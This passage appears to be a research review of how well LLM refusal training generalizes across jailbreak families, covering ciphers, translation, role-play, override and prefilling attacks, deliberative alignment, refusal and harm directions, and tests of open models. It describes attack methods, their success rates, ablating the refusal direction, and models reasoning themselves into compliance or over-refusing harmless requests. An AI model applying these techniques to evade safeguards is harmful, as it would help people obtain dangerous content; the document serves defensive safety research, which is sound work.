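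Training to refuse harmful requests seems to transfer less reliably across languages. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it carried over poorly to rare languages, and in one case to Chinese. This may be because a model can avoid toxic words by suppressing the neurons that promote them, while refusing also requires recognizing what the user wants. In later work, DeepRefusal carried over well to five other languages, but the training in *CHASE* gave no protection against translation into rare ones.

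More recent work suggests that English tests still miss many failures. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a set of harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages. They removed the harmful details from existing prompts, translated the resulting templates, and filled the gaps with people, places and things from the local culture. For several models, attacks that failed in English worked once translated. The versions with local details exposed further failures, so directly translating an English test would still make a model look safer than it is. The researchers also report that training on data built from templates improved safety in languages other than English.

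### From one cipher to another

There is much less evidence on whether a patch against one cipher protects against another. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry* found a safety gap with two transformations, but it did not patch one and test the other. Peng and colleagues' filter blocked Morse code after training on other codes, but a filter can do that based on the text's form alone. A chat model patched against one cipher might also learn to refuse requests based on their form.

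A good test would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests in one cipher, then measure how often it complies with harmful requests in a second cipher that it reads equally well. The test should also include harmless requests in the second cipher, to show whether the model had learned to judge the decoded request or to refuse ciphers in general. Li and colleagues' results suggest that protection would carry over if the model represents the decoded text from both ciphers similarly by the time it decides whether to refuse.

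### Teaching the policy itself

If models often recognize an encoded request too late, they might do better by decoding it in writing before they decide. Deliberative alignment trains them to reason in this way. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company blames jailbreaks partly on models having to respond instantly, and partly on their having to work out the rules from labelled examples. Its method teaches the model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering:

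1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Put the relevant policy in the system prompt and have the model write its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which can see the policy, filters out poor examples.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores the answers.

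In an example from OpenAI, a user encoded a request with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The o1 model decoded the message in its reasoning, identified that the user wanted to avoid the police, compared this with the policy and refused. Because the decoded request was in plain English, refusals learned from plain English could apply.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. It says the model generalized strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but its announcement gives no success rates for encodings or languages left out of the safety training. The generalization was incomplete, since o1-preview answered most past-tense requests. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the method, adds that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that don't reason this way, and that attackers will probably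 find new ones aimed at the reasoning.

The safety reasoning in the training data may also have to be in the same language as the prompt. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, which describes a small project, notes that reasoning models learn to reason in the user's language. A model that has seen safety reasoning only in English then has to reason about safety in another language. Translating the reasoning as well as the prompts worked better than safety training in English alone, though the project presents the language mismatch as an interpretation, not a proven cause.

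The method has also worked on smaller models, but to very different degrees. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tested small models that had learned from the reasoning of larger ones. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B.

### Direct refusals compared with safety reasoning

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, compared the two kinds of training on the same harmful requests. They started from Llama 3.1 base models, which had no chat or safety training, and used 5,000 plain harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. In one version, GPT-4o wrote a short refusal to each harmful request. In the other, GPT-4o followed written guidelines that told it to work in steps, reflect on them, rate their safety from 0 to 1 and base its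 final answer on the ratings. The researchers kept only examples that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. As in deliberative alignment, they then removed the guidelines from the prompts. Training minimizes

loss = −log P(reasoning, answer | request)

so the model learns to produce the reasoning as well as the refusal.

None of the five attacks tested appeared in the training data. The table shows their success rates when the model gave its most likely answer, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3.

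| | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, safety reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| SelfCipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Both kinds of training almost eliminated compliance with plain requests, but safety reasoning protected much better against every unseen attack. The protection was still uneven, with relative reductions on the smaller model ranging from 100% for SelfCipher to 29% for PAIR. As with suffix training, attacks that reword the request were the hardest to stop.

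The SelfCipher result is weak evidence about real ciphers. SelfCipher prompts describe the conversation as being in a cipher, but everything is written in ordinary language. The model had nothing to decode, so the result is closer to evidence of resistance to role-play.

Safety reasoning also helped less on a model that already had safety training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the success rate of persuasion only from 32% to 26%, and of past-tense requests from 21% to 6%. With circuit breakers the rates were 4% and 2%, and with latent adversarial training both were 2%. However, both alternatives can cause considerable over-refusal. The main tests of usefulness for safety reasoning covered coding, mathematics and tool use, and didn't measure over-refusal.

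### Does the model already know how to refuse?

Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that the models given direct refusals had the knowledge to resist these attacks but did not use it reliably. Their evidence comes from best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers the same prompt N times. As *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, the conference version of the paper, explains, an attack fails if the classifier rates even one of the N answers as safe. This is the reverse of the usual rule, under which one harmful answer is enough for the attacker. If each answer is harmful with probability h, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability

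h^N

The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on direct refusals.

| Attack | Most likely answer | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5% |
| SelfCipher | 58% | 34% | 16.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 64% | 32% |

The drops are large, but the standard is very lenient. A model that gave a harmful answer 95% of the time would still pass about 96% of the tests that use 64 answers. With that many answers, the classifier is also more likely to mistake at least one harmful answer for a safe one, and it could count a confused or irrelevant answer as safe.

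The model's knowledge also appears to have gaps. If every persuasion prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer, an attack success rate of 64% with eight answers per prompt would imply a rate of about 3% with 64 answers. The actual rate was 32%, so there were probably many prompts that the model almost never refused. Best-of-N sampling therefore shows that the model can refuse many disguised requests, but not that it recognizes most of them as harmful. It also isn't a defence by itself, because something would still have to pick out the safe answer.

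### Reasoning, training data or extra computation

When a model is trained to reason about safety, its training examples are longer and contain explanations, often written by a stronger model, and the trained model does more computation before it answers. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

Adding more direct refusals to the training data does not seem to be enough. When Wang, Qin and colleagues increased their number from 800 to 5,000, the smaller model became more vulnerable to human-written jailbreaks (from 31.5% to 45.5%), SelfCipher (50% to 58%) and persuasion (84% to 92%). Only past-tense attacks became less effective (66% to 50%). The larger set also contained twelve times as many helpful examples, which may have made the model more willing to comply.

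Extra computation doesn't explain everything either. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained models with three versions of safety reasoning on the smaller dataset, adding one element at a time.

| Training | Human-written jailbreaks | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 31.5% | 50% |
| Reasoning in steps | 30% | 2.5% |
| Steps, reflection and safety ratings | 11% | 2% |
| The same, with the final answer based on the ratings | 4.5% | 0.5% |

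Reasoning in steps stopped nearly all SelfCipher attacks but barely affected human-written jailbreaks. In one example, the model wrote that a request was harmful and then answered it anyway. A model trained with ratings gave its own reasoning the lowest score, 0, and still gave a harmful answer. Only the last version explicitly connected its safety judgement to its decision about whether to answer. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, though length may also have played a part, since each added element made the reasoning longer.

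The PAIR results support this. After seeing that most of the successful attacks used invented roles or scenarios, the researchers put a guideline about roles in front of each prompt. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 14% on the smaller reasoning model and from 58% to 4% on the larger one. On the models trained with direct refusals, it stayed at 96% for one and fell from 94% to 84% for the other. The reasoning models could apply a new guideline without more training. But the researchers wrote the guideline in response to PAIR, so this result doesn't test protection against an unseen attack.

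Some results suggest that a model can learn from safety data that contains no written reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from the refusals in its training data and kept it in the harmless examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 29.6% to 27.0%, though the model also got a little worse at reasoning tasks. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model, and the effect differed between models. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, want the safety benefit without written reasoning because visible reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model makes its decisions.

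Longer reasoning can help or hurt. *On Deliberative Alignment* notes that o1 did somewhat better with more computation per answer. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found the opposite with altered inputs. Its measure of lost alignment rose from 7.3% without reasoning to 16.6% with long reasoning on Qwen3-8B, and from 3.1% to 5.4% on Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on unaltered inputs improved.

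A model's reasoning can also lead it to comply with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that became more compliant after training on harmless reasoning tasks. Even when the prompt contained no jailbreak, they played down the harm in a request while reasoning and then helped with it. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely fixed the problem without harming their other reasoning. The models were already using extra computation to reason, so the improvement must have come from what the new examples taught them to do with it.

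*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that models often stay strongly biased towards their initial decision, even when the reasoning that follows reads like deliberation. Training on reasoning might then work mainly by changing that initial decision. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives this idea some support. It compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on safety reasoning and preference training on three models, and found that fine-tuning on safety reasoning consistently changed how the models computed refusals internally. No single method spread refusal across many components, preserved general ability and also left refusals easy to correct with small edits.

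## What the internal states of models show about shared causes

How far a patch can generalize depends partly on how attacks work inside the model. Training that fixes one weakness should help against every family of attacks if they all disable refusal in the same way, but a developer may need a separate patch for each family if each works differently. Researchers can look for shared causes in the activations of open models.

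### Three ways to compare attacks

The simplest method is to subtract averages. The "jailbreak vector" for one class of attack is

v = average of ( h(request with the jailbreak) − h(same request without it) )

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. If two classes of attack change the activations in similar ways, their vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

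A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the activations. It computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Both methods show only correlations, and a probe may detect something that tends to accompany harm rather than harm itself. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested this for a probe on an early layer. The probe separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it was largely detecting topic.

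An intervention adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, while the model runs. The prompt and weights stay the same, so any change in the answer must come from the change in activations. This makes an intervention stronger evidence than a correlation, but it needs a random vector as a control because any large disturbance can spoil an answer. However, if adding a direction stops an attack, this shows only that the direction can control refusal, and the attack may have worked through a different mechanism.

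### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from those for 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. Each subtraction gave a direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions.

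Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training all build on this finding.

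The study's evidence about attacks is much more limited, since it covers one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

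Later work found more than one direction. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including prompts that were harmful, lacked necessary information or asked for things the model can't do. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6.

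Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular styles and subjects. Different reasons for refusing can therefore act through the same core, and an intervention on it won't distinguish between them.

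### Recognizing harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. When a model wrongly accepts a harmful request, its internal state clusters with those for other harmful requests at the first position, but with those for accepted requests at the second. The model seems to encode whether the request is harmful first, and whether it will refuse or answer a few tokens later.

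In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one makes the model refuse ordinary requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish their effects. They described a harmless request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

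In the comments on the online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make refusal words more likely. That weakens the claim that it represents a decision to refuse, but the harm direction still had a different effect.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left much of the harm signal in place. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 classified 75% of persuasion prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2's internal state therefore contained usable information about the harm in these prompts, even though its refusals did not reflect it.

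### Vectors that work across attack classes

The best evidence for a shared cause comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. Using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, they computed vectors for the types that worked on each model. On four fairly vulnerable models, these included role-play, agreeable openings, instructions not to refuse, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes. On three Llama models, only two or three types worked well enough to compute vectors.

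The vectors for different types of jailbreak were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 on the four vulnerable models. Vectors for happiness and for an Italian translation that had failed as a jailbreak were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

Ball and colleagues then took attacks that had already succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%, and subtracted one vector at a time from the activations. The table shows the percentage of these attacks that still worked, averaged over the vectors.

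| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without the harm direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The averages include each vector's effect on its own class, but the transfer was nearly complete in many cases. On both Vicuna models and on Qwen, the vector computed from GCG suffixes stopped every attack tested, including fluent ones that look nothing like a suffix. The Llama results come from only 37 to 50 attacks per model. The identical figures of 35.4% may be a copying error, since their standard deviations also match.

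The middle column suggests that the vectors share a component related to harm. When Ball and colleagues removed a computed harm direction from each jailbreak vector, the vectors became much less effective on every model except MPT. Successful attacks also lowered the harm signal at the end of the request, and this effect was again weakest on MPT. But the size of the drop did not predict how often an attack worked. A role-play attack succeeded on Qwen about 96% of the time with a fairly small drop, while requests for poems caused one of the largest drops and succeeded less often than most other attacks. The harm signal therefore matters, but it can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

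Joad and colleagues' results suggest a less optimistic reading of the transfer. Subtracting a jailbreak vector partly amounts to adding the harm direction, which makes models refuse even harmless requests. A push towards refusal would stop attacks of every class, whatever their causes. Ball and colleagues measured side effects with a general-knowledge test, on which Qwen lost up to 16 percentage points, but that test doesn't measure over-refusal. The experiment shows that changing a single direction can stop many attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the attacks all work by suppressing that direction.

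The tests also left out Base64, the letter-shifting cipher ROT13 and multi-turn attacks. Ball and colleagues note that many-shot attacks may work quite differently.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations on the prompt. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. The researchers then left the ten most successful attacks out of the training data, one at a time.

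| Model | Known attacks | Left-out attack, linear probe | Left-out attack, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over 80% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Over 80% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | At least 70% | 41% | 51% |

Accuracy on the left-out attacks was often no better than guessing. The only clear exception was Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

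A probe may have low accuracy even when the signal is present, because its threshold reflects how often the training attacks succeeded. If a new attack succeeds much more or less often, the probe can still rank its prompts correctly but put most of them on the wrong side of the threshold. AUROC would distinguish this case from a missing signal, because it measures ranking without depending on a threshold. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

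The study's interventions on model activations suggest that the relevant features are partly non-linear. Without intervention, the five models complied with an average of 21% of plain harmful requests. Using a linear probe to push the activations towards those associated with failed attacks lowered this to 15.2%, and using a neural-network probe lowered it to 4.8%. Pushing the other way with the neural-network probe raised compliance to 41%. These probes were trained on all the attacks together, so the interventions show that the features affect compliance but not that they carry over between attacks.

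The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Ball and colleagues compared attacked prompts with plain ones and then pushed the model towards refusal. Kirch and colleagues predicted which attacked prompts would work. Attacks could all ultimately prevent refusal, even if the features that determine whether they succeed differ between attacks.

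*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such differences between three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Human-written DAN prompts left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR prompts, which reword the request, suppressed the harm signal and left the refusal signal high. CodeAttack prompts, which disguise the request as programming, suppressed both, producing signals much like those of harmless prompts. Once the model began a harmful answer to a DAN or PAIR prompt, both signals became strong, but too late to stop the answer. The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with Coalson and Hong's finding that every attack they examined weakened the refusal direction, although the two studies measured their directions differently.

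Probes trained on one type of attack sometimes work on others. *BASIS* (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing. Probes trained on any one of six types of injection worked well on the other five. All six types insert a competing instruction, so they probably have more in common than a cipher and an emotional appeal do.

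### Instructions that are dangerous only in the physical world

A model's representation of harm could also cover less than the word "harm" suggests. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions to household robots. Some are openly harmful, such as an order to set fire to a curtain, while others sound harmless but are dangerous to carry out, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave.

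Probes trained on the openly harmful instructions detected about 90% of new ones. They detected only 19.8% of the physically dangerous instructions on the smallest of four Qwen2.5 models, about 32% on the other three, and 38% on Phi-3.5-mini, the best result. Probes trained on the physically dangerous instructions detected 67% to 85% of the openly harmful ones. Probes trained on both kinds detected 77% to 87% of the physically dangerous instructions.

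The study calls both kinds "jailbreaks", but neither disguises a request to get past a refusal, so the result is better evidence about transfer between kinds of harm than between attack families. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. The first probe may also have learned little more than vocabulary, because the openly harmful instructions were chosen by searching for 25 keywords. It raised no false alarms on safe tasks, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more of the dangers.

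### Harm stays readable when refusal weakens

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. After brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-3.1-8B began answering a request for help with robbing a bank. After the same amount of training on school mathematics, it still refused. The model trained on instructions may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have kept it but stopped using it to decide when to refuse.

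Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. They trained harm probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the new versions. A probe retrained on each version could have found the information in a new place, whereas a frozen one shows whether it is still where it was. They measured

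separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless ones) / spread of the scores

and divided the result by the separation in the original model, so 1 means no change. The table shows the medians. A version counts as weakened if it complied with at least ten percentage points more harmful requests than the original.

| | End of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
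| Refusal kept (54 versions) | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Refusal weakened (84 versions) | 1.03 | 0.38 |

At the end of the request, every version separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original did, even one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The separation shrank just before the answer, and versions that complied more tended to have less of it (a correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

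Some of this change is unrelated to harm, since a frozen probe for request length also got worse just before the answer, though its decline followed compliance less closely. On requests from other sources, the harm probes were weaker to begin with, and the weakened versions kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, because they did not intervene on either signal. The study shows that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it, but none of the requests used a jailbreak, so it did not test whether jailbreaks cause this.

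### A general representation with a narrow link

Together, these findings suggest a model could have a fairly general representation of harm that triggers refusal only for some forms of prompt. A simple formula expresses the idea:

refusal signal = strength of the link × harm signal

In this invented example, the model refuses if the refusal signal is above 0.5, and the developer patches it against suffixes.

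| Prompt | Harm signal | Link before | Refusal signal before | Link after | Refusal signal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Suffix (in the training data) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Role-play (unseen) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Cipher (unseen) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The patch strengthens the link for suffixes but leaves role-play as effective as before, even though the harm signal is equally strong in both. A patch that strengthened the link for every form of prompt would stop role-play too, but not the cipher, because the harm signal there is too weak for even a strengthened link to work.

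This account fits the DAN prompts, the persuasion prompts that Zhao and colleagues' detector caught, and perhaps prefilling. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) read the harm signal during prefilling attacks on a small Qwen model and caught every attack with no false alarms, even though the model had not refused. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations for jailbreak prompts tend to start near those for harmful requests and move towards those for harmless requests in later layers. A detector built on this pattern and trained without jailbreaks had an average AUROC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama 2 7B.

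*AttentionSwitch* gives the account some indirect support. Its defense rescales existing attention heads, which probably can't teach a model much about harm that it doesn't already represent. Yet training only on plain harmful requests stopped most jailbreaks, and the defended models still let through 98.5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

The harm signal itself was weak for other attacks, including CodeAttack and, as *How Alignment Routes* found, ciphers. A middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adjusts to the defence. The probe read only one layer, so the signal may have survived in others.

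### How to test the account

HARC comes closest to a test. It trains a model so that the harm and refusal signals are both high for harmful requests and both low for harmless ones. For a harmful request, part of the training minimizes

loss = max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

where m is a target level. The loss is zero only when both signals reach m. The training applies this to the prompt and to the start of the answer, using plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the same data with ordinary refusals. The table shows attack success rates, with over-refusal on XSTest in the last column.

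| Model | Training | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| | Refusals | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| | HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| | Refusals | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| | HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

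HARC cut the success of persuasion attacks by 98% and 95%, but cut CodeAttack's success by only 17% and 18%. The account predicts this pattern, because CodeAttack leaves little harm signal for HARC to connect to refusal. Ordinary refusal training did about as well as HARC against PAIR, so HARC's clearest advantage is that it blocked attacks while reducing over-refusal. A model should behave this way if it refuses in response to harm rather than alarming words.

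HARC's loss raises the harm signal as well as the refusal signal, and its training also includes written refusals, so the improvement could come from better recognition of harm, a stronger link between the two signals, or practice at refusing. None of the four attacks used suffixes, ciphers or many-shot prompts.

A cleaner experiment would train a model on one attack family, along with harmless requests in the same form, and measure the harm and refusal signals for every family before and after training. If the link is narrow, training should raise the refusal signal for the trained family but change it little for the others, and the harm signal should change little for any family.

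The experiment would also need an intervention to find out why each unseen attack still works. Simply adding the harm direction is too crude. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, this restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful prompts at best, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Researchers could instead set the harm signal of each attacked prompt to its level for the same request in plain form. They would do the same for harmless requests in the same disguise, so the intervention wouldn't make those look harmful. If the model then refused the harmful request, the attack would have worked by hiding the harm. If it still complied, the fault would lie in the link or somewhere else. Setting the refusal signal in the same way would help to tell which.

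## Tests of released models and of attackers who adapt

In most of the experiments so far, researchers patched a model themselves and knew what was in the training data. Tests of released models show how well developers' own safety training works in practice, but they are harder to interpret. Outsiders rarely know which attacks a company trained on, so they can't tell whether a family of attacks is new to the model. They also rarely have the pre-patch version of the model, which they would need to calculate a relative reduction.

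A commercial service may also put filters around the model, and an outsider sees only the combined result. Anthropic said at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that when the model's filters detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. A refusal that seems to come from Fable 5 may therefore reflect the filter's decision and Opus 4.8's training. Researchers can run open models without filters, so tests of them reveal more about what the models learned.

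### Five attack families on seven open models

On 1 November 2026, Niloy and Rahaman ran seven open models on their own computers, using 50 prompts from each of five groups. One group was plain requests. Role-play prompts asked the model to act as an unrestricted character, and override prompts claimed to cancel the model's rules. Hypothetical prompts presented the request as fiction, education or speculation, and obfuscated prompts used ciphers, odd spellings or other languages. The table shows how often a language-model judge rated an answer as at least partly harmful.

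| Model | Plain | Role-play | Override | Hypothetical | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 62% | 36% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 6% | 82% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 6% | 8% | 66% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 14% | 4% | 56% | 56% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0% | 6% | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 6% | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| All seven | 7.7% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 53.4% | 62.3% |

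The six models other than Mistral resisted role-play and override attacks almost as well as plain requests. On average, role-play succeeded 6% of the time, override attacks 3% and plain requests 1%, while hypothetical prompts succeeded 47% of the time. Role-play as an unrestricted character and override commands are among the best-known jailbreaks, so developers have probably trained against them. If so, the protection did not extend to hypothetical framing, which is closely related to role-play. However, Niloy and Rahaman don't report using the same harmful requests in every group, so the hypothetical prompts may have asked for milder things.

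The results change if only clearly harmful answers count, of which there were about 45 among 1,750. Mistral gave 22 of them, and about 25 were answers to obfuscated prompts. That leaves too few to rank the other groups.

The rates for obfuscated prompts are also suspiciously similar across models, ranging from 56% to 72%, even though the same models differ greatly on hypothetical prompts. The judge may have scored muddled attempts at decoding as partly harmful. It received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. Maple and colleagues had found that eight other open models gave unsafe answers to encoding attacks less than 15% of the time, which is closer to the 7.1% of obfuscated prompts that drew a clearly harmful answer here.

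Niloy and Rahaman also tried a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests whatever their framing or encoding. On 20 role-play and obfuscated prompts, this cut the attack success rate by 40 percentage points for both models tested, to 10% for Mistral-7B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests the models could recognize many disguised requests but didn't always use that ability. But the scores come from the faulty phrase-matching judge, and Niloy and Rahaman didn't test whether the system prompt also made the models refuse harmless requests.

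### Old weaknesses in new models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the safeguards of AI models, found a much larger gap between plain and disguised requests in two recent Chinese models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

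One of the three was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The other two used an invented authority and a prefilled answer. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek may never have trained the new model against the old jailbreak, in which case the result shows nothing about how well a patch generalizes. It does show that the model refused every plain request yet had almost no protection against three quite different attacks. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

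Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report a similar gap in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers prefilled its answer with the same short text each time. Prefilling is a well-known weakness. Recovery training had nearly eliminated it on Llama-3 8B in Xie and colleagues' tests, so the same training might have helped Kimi too.

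Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the earlier Kimi K3 as an agent on cybersecurity tasks. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, according to NIST, the US standards agency, and The Decoder reports that it did so without resistance. The newer model almost always refused direct requests for help with cyberattacks in FAR.AI's tests. Moonshot AI, which makes both models, may have improved its training in between, or refusals learned from single requests may not carry over to long technical tasks.

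Combining attacks can also defeat a model that resists them separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* combined methods that gpt-oss-20b had mostly resisted individually, which raised the success rate from one of seven categories of harm (14.3%) to five (71.4%).

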